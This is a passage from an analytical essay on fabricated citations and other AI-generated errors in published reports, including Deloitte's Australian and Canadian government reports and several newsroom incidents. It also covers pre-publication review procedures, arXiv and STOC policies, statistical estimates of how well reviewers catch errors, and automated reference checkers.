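Naito's argument applies to institutions that must deal with whatever outsiders send. It doesn't cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, for example, because the institution controls its own caseload. Microsoft Learn and CNET seem to fall outside it too, since a company that publishes more than its editors can check can publish less or hire more people. But a documentation team that receives AI drafts from hundreds of engineers and outside vendors may have little control over the flow, even if its employer does.

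A publisher that publishes only as much as its reviewers can check gives up much of the output AI could provide. On a subset of GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test AI, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews everything, AI can make the work at most 3.7 times as fast, even if it writes instantly and never makes a mistake. A manager who expected a hundredfold speedup will be tempted to skip the review.

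Tools can raise that limit by cutting the time it takes to review each item. Naito replies that an AI checker needs checking too as long as a person remains accountable, and that a one-off saving in time only postpones the overload. But if the number of items grows by 30 per cent a year, a 95 per cent saving would postpone the overload by 11 years, which is a long time in a field that changes this fast. Tools may also keep improving, and if they cut review time by 23 per cent every year, they would offset that growth.

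Lijo's experiment gives some reason for optimism about checking facts that software can look up. All its sessions together would have cost $9.27 at list prices, and a full check found every planted error. Naito concedes that the capacity argument would lose its force if software could verify a growing share of what institutions receive. Software can already test whether a cited study exists, but deciding whether the study supports the sentence that cites it still requires a reviewer's time or an AI system with a measured error rate.

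## What published errors cost the publisher and others

Few readers can check a long report, so they judge it partly by the errors they happen to notice. Someone who finds that a footnote cites a nonexistent book will start to doubt the other footnotes, and perhaps the conclusions too. How far that doubt should spread depends on the kind of error and on how the publisher produced the rest of the report.

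### Judging a document by one error

An error is strong evidence of carelessness if it is common in unchecked documents and rare in checked ones. Suppose one report in ten goes out unchecked, and fabricated references appear in half of the unchecked reports but in only 2 per cent of the checked ones. When a reader finds one, the chance that nobody checked the report is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 74 per cent

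A misprint has much less effect. If misprints appear in 60 per cent of unchecked reports and 40 per cent of checked ones, finding one raises the chance that the report was unchecked from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate a real difference between the two errors. A quick search would normally expose a fabricated reference, so its presence suggests that nobody searched. The garbled words in Microsoft's Git diagram were similarly damaging because anyone who had read the labels would have seen them.

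A published error is good reason to doubt other statements that went through the same process. It is weaker reason to doubt material that other people produced by other methods, or that independent evidence supports. In a consultant's report, for example, one team may have spent months testing software while someone else tidied the footnotes in the last week. Fabricated footnotes would then be poor evidence about the tests. But readers usually can't see how the work was divided, so they have to take the publisher's word for it just after the error has given them reason not to.

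### The Deloitte Australia report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. Under this framework, a computer system automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations, for example by pausing their benefits. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025, at a cost of AU$440,000.

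Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

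The most serious error concerned Deanna Amato's court challenge to robodebt, the government's automated scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment by "Justice Davis". According to emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released, the judge's name is Davies, and the court order has no paragraph 25 or 26 and does not contain the quotation. The case number that Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

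The department had read the draft, and three days before delivery an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 faults in its footnotes and references. Nine were broken links and three involved page numbers. Testing links could not expose the invented book, because Deloitte's citation for it had no link.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) has since released. Its team had used a tool based on ChatGPT, with the client's consent, to analyse the computer system's code. Shortly before delivery, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's AI platform, to shorten a summary of the Amato case and complete the citations in the right style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

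This account fits several of the false references. Crawford had co-written a chapter in a 2021 book from the publisher Deloitte named. An article credited to the welfare scholar Terry Carney had the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title. A language model completing a partial citation could easily produce such mixtures of correct and incorrect details.

In a letter of 8 September, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released separately, a deputy secretary also complained that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without mentioning that AI had caused them. She demanded the return of the final instalment of AU$97,587.11, about 22 per cent of the fee. The department confirmed to CFO Dive, a trade publication, that Deloitte had repaid the money.

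A revised report appeared on the department's website on 3 October, just before a long weekend. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that Deloitte had removed more than a dozen false references and the invented quotation, and had added a statement that the work had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The statement covered only the analysis of the code, which was the use of AI the department had agreed to. It did not cover the use that, by Deloitte's own account, had produced the false citations.

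### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings, but it initially understated their extent. On 22 August it assured the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". The invented quotation was in the body of the report, and a journalist asked about it five days later. In its draft reply to the press, Deloitte wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", although one of the cited books did not exist. By late September it had conceded that its summary of the Amato case contained errors.

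Rudge considered the quotation worse than the references, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was following the law. An invented quotation from a judge misstates the law to a government that relies on the report. Deloitte removed the quotation without changing any recommendation, so either no recommendation depended on it or Deloitte did not reconsider the ones that did.

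In its letter of 22 August, Deloitte proposed to replace six citations of Crawford's invented book, which pointed to various pages, with citations of a single real chapter, without page numbers. It replaced an invented article on social security attributed to Carolyn Adams with a real one by her about the office of Australia's information commissioner, a different subject. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (2025), Rudge observed that the revised report sometimes replaced a single fabricated reference with five or more real ones. To him, this suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

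For the passages on law and policy, Deloitte's claim may be true because the findings never rested on the removed references, which would be embarrassing for the firm. Rudge thought Deloitte had cited scholars without reading them, as "tokens of legitimacy".

The findings about the computer system had other support, including interviews and internal documents cited in some footnotes, and Deloitte's own examination of the code. Rudge probably went too far when he told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done "the core analysis". The false references came from a different task, and no published evidence shows whether the code analysis was right, since the interviews and the detailed analysis are not public. He was more cautious with The Guardian, where he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.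 The Commonwealth Ombudsman, for example, had already found that hundreds of suspensions of welfare payments were unlawful.

Deloitte's claim is plausible for the main findings about the system, but nobody outside the firm appears to have tested it. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review that confirmed it. That review did not find everything, as a further corrected version replaced the revised report in February 2026, according to the report's download page, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

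The loss of trust created extra work for the department's staff. Officials checked the references line by line and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review, about 20 of them because they could not find the work. Many of the others had small faults, such as a wrong year. The officials were inconsistent, noticing that Deloitte had given the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in three footnotes but missing the same mistake in two others.

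### The Newfoundland and Labrador report

A second Deloitte report, longer and more expensive than the first, advised the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its health workforce. The province, which is short of nurses and doctors, paid just under CA$1.6 million for the 526-page report and released it in May 2025. In November *The Independent*, a local news outlet, revealed that the report cited papers that did not exist. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), some of the invented papers credited real researchers who had never worked together.

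Deloitte Canada defended itself much as the Australian firm had. It stood by its recommendations and promised to make a small number of corrections to citations. It said AI had not written the report but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations".

This defence is harder to accept than the Australian one, because Deloitte had used some of the invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. A province deciding whether to pay nurses to stay needs to know what such payments have achieved elsewhere. If the evidence is a paper that does not exist, Deloitte would have to find a real study with the same result or withdraw the conclusion, not just correct the citation.

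The province's health department has since told Canadian Accountant, a trade publication, that the report's long-term value lay in a model for forecasting staffing needs, and that the false citations had not affected the model. That may well be right, if the model relies on staffing data and not on the cited papers. But the department was defending a report it had already paid for, and it did not mention the cost-effectiveness conclusions.

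The case also shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible. A complainant asked the province's accounting regulator to investigate. According to FIPA, a Canadian group that campaigns for freedom of information, the regulator declined in a letter of 28 May 2026 because the province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., not Deloitte LLP. No refund had been announced when Paoli wrote in late November 2025.

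### Governments and newsrooms in 2026

Other governments have had similar trouble. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases up to June 2026 in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents.

News organisations have published many more such errors, with varying consequences. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list in *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. In one case, *The New York Times* published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as a quotation from him. Such a summary may describe a politician's position fairly and still be false as a quotation, because readers take the wording to be his. An editor who knew Poilievre's views well might have been the least likely to question it.

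The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-generated column under the name of an author who did not exist. The outlet said it suspected nothing until the supposed author sent an invoice under a different name. In 2025, *Wired* had also discovered a fake freelancer through a routine payment, after its editing missed the deception.

Crikey, an Australian news site, took down a series of articles because the writer had broken its policy by using ChatGPT while editing them. Tobitt's summary mentions no false statements in the articles. If they were accurate, readers lost sound work and the writer lost the credit for it, but Crikey could show that it enforced its policy. A publisher that tells readers it does not use AI can therefore be harmed by using it, even if every sentence is true.

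### People credited with work they never wrote

Published errors can also harm people who had no part in the publication. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher in Nova Scotia, found that Deloitte's Canadian report credited her with a paper that does not exist. She had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. The Australian report also credited nonexistent work to Crawford and Adams, and to Björn Regnell, a professor at Lund University in Sweden.

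An invented title in a reference list probably does a scholar little harm by itself, but it matters more when the false citation also attributes an opinion to the scholar. A journalist pointed out that Deloitte had used Carney's work to justify a recommendation about the system's design, although his real article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and argued that a more flexible system would answer Carney's concern. Whoever is right, readers who trust Carney on welfare might have given the recommendation more weight because of his name. Fabricated references in scientific papers tend to name researchers who publish a lot, so well-known scholars are probably most at risk.

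Scholars who are falsely cited may never find out. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, learned that an article in *Disability Studies Quarterly* had falsely cited her only because the journal's editor wrote to her in March 2026. The journal was retracting the article, and the editor apologised to all six scholars it had falsely cited. Richardson told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that she suspects most such citations are never discovered. Writing to six people cannot have taken the editor long, but Richardson regarded it as an extra step, and Deloitte did not promise to do the same in its letters to its client.

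Jobseekers who might lose their benefits had the most at stake in the Australian report. There is no evidence that the false references harmed any of them. But the report criticised a punitive system, and the false references would have given the department an excuse to ignore that criticism if it had wanted to. The department kept the recommendations.

### Whether the loss lasts

Deloitte's refund was small for a firm with annual revenue of US$70.5 billion, and on its own it gives a consultancy only a modest reason to check. The Australian report had 141 footnotes. If checking each one took five minutes and an hour of staff time cost AU$200, the whole list would cost

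141 × 5 ÷ 60 × 200 ≈ AU$2,350

The refund was about 40 times the cost of checking. A firm that considered only refunds would therefore save money by checking if more than about one in 40 unchecked reports led to a refund. Nobody knows the real proportion. In the Lancet audit, publishers had acted on only about one in 60 affected papers, but consultants' reports to governments may attract more scrutiny than medical papers.

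Deloitte's other costs were probably larger, but they are harder to count. In October its Australian chief executive wrote to the department to apologise and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). By December the partner responsible for the report was leaving, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), and the Department of Finance had written to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year to ask about its work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the Department of Finance was also reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers. The outcome does not seem to be public.

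There is little sign that clients left Deloitte. The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, lists large consultancy contracts active in the second half of 2025. Deloitte held several, including contracts worth about AU$7.5 million each with the defence and education departments and a AU$9.1 million contract for property advice to the Department of Finance itself. But the list gives no signing dates, so some or all of these contracts may predate the scandal. It also leaves out contracts worth less than AU$2 million, such as the one for the welfare report, and does not show whether any agency chose another consultancy over Deloitte.

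The errors did not obviously deter business partners either. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that three days after the revised report appeared, the AI company Anthropic announced a deal to make its Claude models available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. Anthropic sells AI, though, so it is hardly a typical judge of Deloitte's reputation.

It is also unclear whether an AI error damages trust more than the same error by a person. Readers may be harsher because they assume nobody did the work, or more forgiving because they blame the tool. Companies seem to expect the harsher response. OpenAI blamed human error for its faulty GPT-5 charts. Deloitte did not answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had generated its errors, though it had told the Department of Finance a month earlier that AI tools were involved. Both firms sell AI or advice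 about it, so they had more reason than most to avoid blaming it.

The known cases cannot settle the question because several things went wrong at once. Deloitte's critics objected to the false references, the undisclosed use of AI, the unconvincing first explanation and the price. An experiment could separate these factors by showing people the same report with the same error, blamed on AI in one version and on an employee in the other. Months later, it could ask them whether they would still rely on the publisher. There seem to be no published experiments that do this for organisations, and few studies of any kind that follow readers or clients for long after an error.

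The public record also contains only the errors that somebody noticed. Rudge caught the invented book because he knew Crawford's work and the title sounded preposterous. If the title had been more plausible, the first version of the Australian report might still be on the department's website. The famous cases therefore involve more harm to the publisher than a published error usually causes, and they can't be used to measure how much unnoticed errors harm the people who rely on them.

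## Review procedures before publication

One reader caught the invented book in Deloitte's report because they happened to know a law professor's work. Publishers need a routine that depends less on luck. The procedure below starts when an author first uses AI and continues after publication. Researchers have tested only parts of it. In experiments, running code and looking up every figure exposed errors that reading missed. The evidence for the other steps comes mostly from past failures.

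### Recording AI use and sorting by harm

The author records which AI tool they used, on which passages, for what task and from what material. A reviewer who knows that a model completed the citations can check those first. The false references in Deloitte's Australian report came from a last-minute use of ChatGPT, so the record has to continue up to the last edit. If AI changes a passage after the check, someone has to check that passage again.

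Writers who save a copy before each AI edit can use software to mark every word the tool changed. Doing so might have helped Alex Preston, a freelancer who reviewed a novel for *The New York Times* in January 2026. Preston used an AI tool on a draft he had written and failed to notice that it had added material from *The Guardian*'s review of the same book, according to Tobitt. A reader spotted the overlap, and the newspaper stopped working with him.

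Keeping the record takes a few minutes per document if the author does it while working. The record is probably of little use unless it guides later checks. Hazra and colleagues found that editors did not make more changes to an abstract when told that AI had written it.

An editor then sorts the contents by the harm an error would do. A second person needs to check a drug dose, a quotation or a command that deletes files. For a date in a background paragraph, the author's own check and an occasional spot check may be enough. Sorting takes minutes and lets reviewers spend more time where an error would do the most harm. Editors can also consider where errors are common. In the Lancet audit, review articles, which summarise the research on a question, had a 57 per cent higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping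 into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Clinical guidelines often rely on such articles, so a medical publisher short of time could start with them. The main risk is ranking something too low, which is easy to do with footnotes.

### Tracing each claim to a source

The author cites the page or paragraph of a source for every factual claim. A reviewer opens each source and compares the figures, the units, the direction of any change and, for quotations, every word. This catches invented sources and real ones that do not support the claim. If the author can't supply a source, the claim should be removed. Searching for a new reference to fit an existing sentence, as Deloitte seems to have done, leaves open whether the sentence was true.

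No other step takes as long. A guide with 60 claims, at five minutes each, needs five hours.

Reviewers also have to check how a sentence combines its facts. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to produce new articles from its reporters' work, and requires the original reporters to review them. Columbia Journalism Review describes one such article in the *Sacramento Bee*, about sexual assault allegations against the politician Eric Swalwell. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters missed the error, presumably because they recognized the details from their own reporting. To catch it, they would have had to check which woman had said what.

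Lijo's AI reviewer found every planted error when it checked every figure, but no comparable test seems to have measured how many errors people find when they trace every claim in a long report.

### Diagrams and code

A subject expert should list the relations a diagram has to show before looking at it, then list the arrows in the diagram and compare the two lists. This order probably helps because seeing the finished diagram first can influence which relations the expert lists. The check helps catch reversed and missing arrows, and may take 15 minutes of costly expert time. The editor also has to assign it to a named person. When *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published its rat figure, one of the reviewers had reportedly considered the figure the journal's responsibility.

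For code, the expert runs every example on a fresh installation of the version the manual describes, because the author's computer may contain components that a reader's lacks. Setting this up takes some effort, but software can then repeat the check with little further work. Good evidence supports this step, since people in *SCCGBench* who only read the code could barely tell whether it would run. Code can run and still do the wrong thing, so the expert should also test it on unusual inputs and compare the results with those described in the text.

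### One person who answers for the result

Before publication, one named person with the power to stop it confirms in writing what they checked. If one editor of Rosenbaum's book had needed to sign a statement that they had compared every quotation with its source, a failure to check them would have been hard to miss. A statement such as "I reviewed this chapter" is too vague to have that effect.

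Requiring someone to sign off on each report before publication is unfair unless they have the time and knowledge to check it. When a manager signs 40 reports a month, the requirement mainly determines who is blamed for errors. Signing takes a minute, but the step can also delay publication when the signer is busy.

The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is an open-source project with thousands of contributors. Under its documentation on AI coding assistants, the person who submits a change must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Every change also needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI tools may not add this line, but an "Assisted-by" line names the tool used.

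Scientific publishers usually hold every author responsible for a paper's content. This gives each author a reason to check it, but also lets each assume that another has done so. To avoid this, a team can agree which author will check the references and record that person's name, while all of them remain responsible.

### A route for corrections

Some errors will still get past review. Readers need an address for reporting them, and a staff member has to read the reports, correct the page and add a dated note of what changed. Staff should also check other published pieces for the same fault. After discovering that an impostor had written two of its essays, *Business Insider* investigated further and removed 38 in total.

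Publishing corrections takes time and is embarrassing, so publishers are tempted to fix errors quietly. When someone noticed the mistake in the *Sacramento Bee* article, the newspaper deleted the sentence without publishing a correction, apparently against McClatchy's own policy. Readers of the first version could go on believing the deleted sentence.

### Vendors and freelancers

Review is harder for material from outside suppliers, because the publisher did not see how it was produced. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. A freelancer had used AI to make the list for King Features, a company that sells material to newspapers. King Features prohibited AI-created content and said the freelancer had not disclosed using it. Editors at the *Sun-Times* did not review the supplement containing the list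 before the newspaper inserted it. Afterwards the newspaper required bought-in material to meet its own editorial standards and carry the supplier's name.

A promise not to use AI is weak protection. Tom Zeller Jr., the editor of the science magazine *Undark*, writes in Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* that since about October 2025 freelancers have had to tick a box confirming that they have read and understood the magazine's AI policy. He says "it hasn't mattered", and AI-written pitches have kept coming, some from established writers.

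It is more useful to ask for things that a person who did the work would already have, such as interview recordings, notes, contact details for sources and the editable file of a diagram. In 2025 the editors of *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, questioned writers whose drafts seemed too neat and too vague. Some supplied false phone numbers or broken links. The magazine had to delay its issue, but the editors found the problem before publication. Talking to the writer can also work, as when *Undark* insisted on a call with a writer who had sent an elaborate pitch and discovered that she did not know its material.

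Fact-checking an article does not verify who wrote it. In June 2026 *Science* published an article by someone posing as Caroline Williams, an established British journalist. The article was accurate, so a fact-check would not have exposed the impostor. The editors and the people interviewed had communicated with the writer only by email. A video call might have prevented the deception, which *Science* took three months to discover.

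These checks burden honest newcomers the most. Brendan Maher, an editor at *Nature*, told Zeller that he now has to distrust anyone new who approaches him. Applying the same checks to every first-time contributor would at least be fairer than acting on suspicion. *Wired* said that new contributors' work should generally get a full fact-check and a senior editor's attention, but it published a fake freelancer's article in 2025 without either.

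### Where the rules draw the line

Many publishers treat help with language differently from help with content. In 2025, Springer Nature's journal policy required authors to document their use of language models but exempted copy-editing. The 2027 call for papers for the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, likewise requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but not small improvements to their own grammar or clarity. *Undark* is stricter and accepts no text that AI has generated or line-edited. Ars Technica, a technology news site, does not publish AI-generated material unless it is labelled.

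Many scientists would draw the line where Springer Nature and STOC do. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (Alves, Kučinskas and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,944 authors who had written for the journal *Astronomy & Astrophysics*. They widely accepted AI for language and administrative tasks and firmly opposed using it to generate content. Only a tenth of the authors invited took part, and opinion may have changed since the survey in mid-2025.

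The distinction depends on AI editing leaving facts unchanged, but it sometimes alters them. Preston's tool added another critic's material, and Rosenbaum says AI altered quotations while "fixing" them. It is reasonable to exempt copy-editing from public disclosure, since labeling every spell-checked article would give readers little information. Leaving it out of the author's internal record is riskier, because reviewers wouldn't know which sentences to recheck.

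A strictly worded policy also fails if nobody applies it. Springer Nature's policy ruled out most AI-generated images, but one of its journals published the garbled autism figure in November 2025. In February 2026, Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) calls the publication of those quotations inconsistent with its written policy.

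### arXiv's suspensions

arXiv lets authors use AI but suspends those who submit its output unchecked. Thomas Dietterich, who announced the penalty in May 2026, set the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors had not checked what a model produced. With such evidence, he argued, "we can't trust anything in the paper". 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and remarks the model left behind, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

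The suspension lasts a year. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can then ask to return, and that some will first have to submit work that has already passed peer review. After three such papers, arXiv typically lifts the restriction. All co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to appear on the paper. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv suspends only the person who posted it, if anyone, and leaves the main sanction to the collaboration. (In some cases, people with no connection to a collaboration have listed it as an author without telling it.)

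The high threshold protects authors who got a page number wrong. But an invented reference is less conclusive evidence of AI use than arXiv's examples suggest, since an author may have copied it in good faith. That author still cited a work without opening it, and may deserve a penalty for not checking even if the suspicion of AI use is mistaken.

Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). arXiv uses software to find suspect papers and accepts complaints from readers. Sigurðsson says such software has a short useful life, because AI changes and authors adapt. In fields where everyone reads new work on arXiv, losing access for a year is so serious that even a small chance of detection could persuade authors to check their papers.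 It is unknown whether the penalty has had this effect, because arXiv does not appear to have published the number of suspensions or the rate of fabricated references since May.

### STOC's video requirement

STOC's organisers were instead worried that authors would submit correct and important results they did not understand. The conference's two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions. In explaining their new rules, the organisers pointed to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose submissions had tripled in a year to 60,000. For 2027 they limited each author to five papers, published all submissions with the authors' names, and required a video for each one. Publishing the submissions also lets reviewers use language models without breaking confidentiality.

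In the video, at least one author must appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

An author who understands the work can record a 25-minute video talk about it in an afternoon, while someone who only prompted a model would have to learn the proof first. The public list of STOC submissions has 1,665 papers. If one member of the 99-person committee watched each video once in full, the committee would spend about 694 hours, or seven hours per member.

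The video tests whether the author understands the paper, which does not guarantee that the paper is right. It is weaker than *Undark*'s phone call because nobody asks questions, and a determined author could rehearse an AI-written script. STOC calls all these rules experiments and plans to review which ones work. The rules did not keep the number of papers down, since the organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, though there might have been more without the limit.

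### The case for a ban, and Crikey

A publisher could avoid much of this work by banning AI. Reviewers miss many errors in fluent text, so keeping AI-generated text out may be safer than relying on editors to correct it. Writers who work from their own notes also know where each statement came from, so they can trace it faster. And a ban is simple to apply once a breach is known, because an editor does not have to prove an error or decide how much AI was too much.

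Global Voices (2025), an international news organisation, gives trust as one of its main reasons for limiting the use of language models. It argues that these models "are not programmed to be factual", even if they are often right. Exclusion can also relieve overworked reviewers. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Moderators can tell whether a paper is about AI by reading it, but they often cannot tell whether AI was used to edit it.

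In June 2024, Crikey announced that it intended to ban AI-generated news, which it called "unhuman slop", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024). In March 2026, it published an article on ethical influence by Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, complained on LinkedIn that AI had written much of it. Tarnawsky told Crikey that she had used ChatGPT to proofread, check that the text made sense, suggest subheadings and sometimes improve the phrasing. Crikey removed the article and three earlier ones in the same series.

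According to Tobitt, Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, acknowledged that the site had never sent Tarnawsky its guidelines and said it needed better ways to catch such problems before publication. Even a contributor who remembered the 2024 announcement might have thought that a ban on AI-generated news still allowed using AI to proofread. So the failure was partly poor communication, which is easy to fix. But sending the guidelines would not have helped Crikey's editors see whether a contributor had followed them.

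Other bans have failed in similar ways. *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* removed an article by the academic Cath Ellis, who had prepared it with Microsoft's Copilot without telling them. Ellis said she had used it to structure her own notes, according to *Incident 1512* in the AI Incident Database. King Features also had a ban when its freelancer invented the reading list. All three cases involved outside contributors, whom editors can supervise less closely than staff.

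These cases do not prove that bans are useless, because writers who obey them never make the news. A ban may well reduce the AI errors an editor has to catch, but no publisher seems to have compared error rates with and without one. A ban also does nothing about human errors and rules out useful help with language. A small newsroom that knows its writers could reasonably choose a ban, as long as it still traces claims to their sources.

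A publication can respond to a breach without removing the article. *The Saturday Paper*, whose publisher also bars AI from producing its journalism, kept Tarnawsky's February article online and added a note about her limited use of ChatGPT.

### Measuring how well a review works

A publisher can measure its own procedure by planting errors. Someone outside the review team adds known errors to a draft and keeps a list. Suppose the reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted errors, a catch rate of 75 per cent, and also 9 real ones. Then

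real errors in the draft ≈ real errors found ÷ catch rate = 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12

so about 3 real errors remain. The result is rough, because a reviewer who finds 15 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 per cent.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Misspelt names are easier to find than a real study cited for something it never found, so a test made of misspellings will overstate how well a reviewer catches errors. Since people miss more errors when errors are rare, a publisher gets a more realistic detection rate by planting one or two a week in ordinary work and adding up the results over several months. Somebody then has to remove every planted error before publication. Using a copy of the draft avoids the risk of publishing one, but reviewers may realise that it is a test. The publisher should also count false alarms, or it will reward reviewers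 for flagging everything.

Another method needs no planted errors. Two people review the same draft without conferring. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and 6 of them are the same. Anna found 6 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60 per cent of errors. If so, her 12 are 60 per cent of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

If two reviewers check the same draft separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. For example, one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. A second full review is expensive, so a publisher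 would do this only for a sample of drafts. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. With 5 shared errors instead of 6, about 7 would remain, and with 7 shared errors, only about 2.

The calculation assumes that Anna is as likely to catch the errors Ben missed as the ones he found. In practice some errors are easy for both of them and others are hard for both. Suppose a draft contains 10 easy errors, of which each reviewer finds 90 per cent, and 20 hard ones, of which each finds 15 per cent. Each reviewer then finds about 9 easy errors and 3 hard ones, 12 in all. They share about 8.1 easy errors (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) but only about 0.45 hard ones (20 × 0.15 × 0.15). The estimate is

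12 × 12 ÷ 8.55 ≈ 17

although the draft contains 30 errors. The reviewers have found between 15 and 16 different ones, so they would conclude that one or two remain when there are more than 14. Their agreement on the easy errors makes them look more thorough than they are. An invented quotation that neither compares with its source has no effect on the estimate at all.

The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on references and the other on diagrams, so that they find few of the same errors. But with AI drafts the greater danger is probably an estimate that is too low, because fluent false statements are hard for any reviewer to spot. A publisher can test for this by planting a known number of such statements and counting how many both reviewers miss.

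## Automatic checks of references, code and claims

Much review work is repetitive, and software can do some of it. Publishers can rely on some of these checks more than others, depending on what the software compares the draft with. Searching a database of publications, running code or using a proof checker produces a result that does not depend on how convincing the text sounds. If a language model judges the draft by reading it, the result is only as reliable as the model.

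### Looking up references

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes CiteVerifier, an open-source program that checks whether cited works exist. The program splits each reference into parts such as author, title and year, then looks for the title in its store of earlier results, in DBLP (an index of computer science publications) and in Google Scholar, and finally on the web. If it finds nothing, a language model rereads the original reference in case the first step garbled the title, and the program searches again.

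CiteVerifier scores the best match by how many single characters someone would have to change to turn one title into the other. A common form of this score is

similarity = 1 − changes needed ÷ length of the longer title

The program flags a reference if the best match scores below 0.9. For an 80-character title, that means more than eight changes. This threshold allows for misprints but catches most differences of more than a word or two.

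Xu and colleagues ran the program on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, published between 2020 and 2025. It flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month looking up each flagged reference at least twice. They found that 1,301 were genuine works that the program had failed to match and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, or 29 per cent of those flagged, were invalid. Of these, 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details.

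The same program did far better on references that language models had generated. The researchers checked 400 of those it had rejected, and 392 (98 per cent) were invalid. The difference arises mainly because invalid references made up half of the AI-generated lists, whereas the audit found only about one in 3,000 in the published papers. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the other published references, but these false alarms still outnumbered the invalid references it caught.

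The audit took 16 people a month, but it covered six years of conferences. The program flagged one reference for every 22 papers, so a journal that publishes 100 papers a year would have four or five references to look up instead of about 3,900.

The number of invalid references the program missed is less certain. The researchers checked 400 of the references it had passed and found no errors. But that result is compatible with an error rate as high as about 0.75 per cent, which would mean more than 16,000 invalid references in 2.2 million. The true number may be much smaller, but the sample is too small to show that the program found most of the invalid references.

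A flag is also poor evidence that an author used AI. Sixteen papers cited a well-known study, AugMix, under the same wrong title. The error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website where conferences handle submissions. The authors may have been careless without using a language model.

The researchers' survey suggests why such mistakes persist. Of 94 researchers, 41.5 per cent admitted pasting in reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Seventy per cent of all respondents strongly supported automatic checks at submission. The sample is small, and actual habits may be worse because people tend to overstate their diligence.

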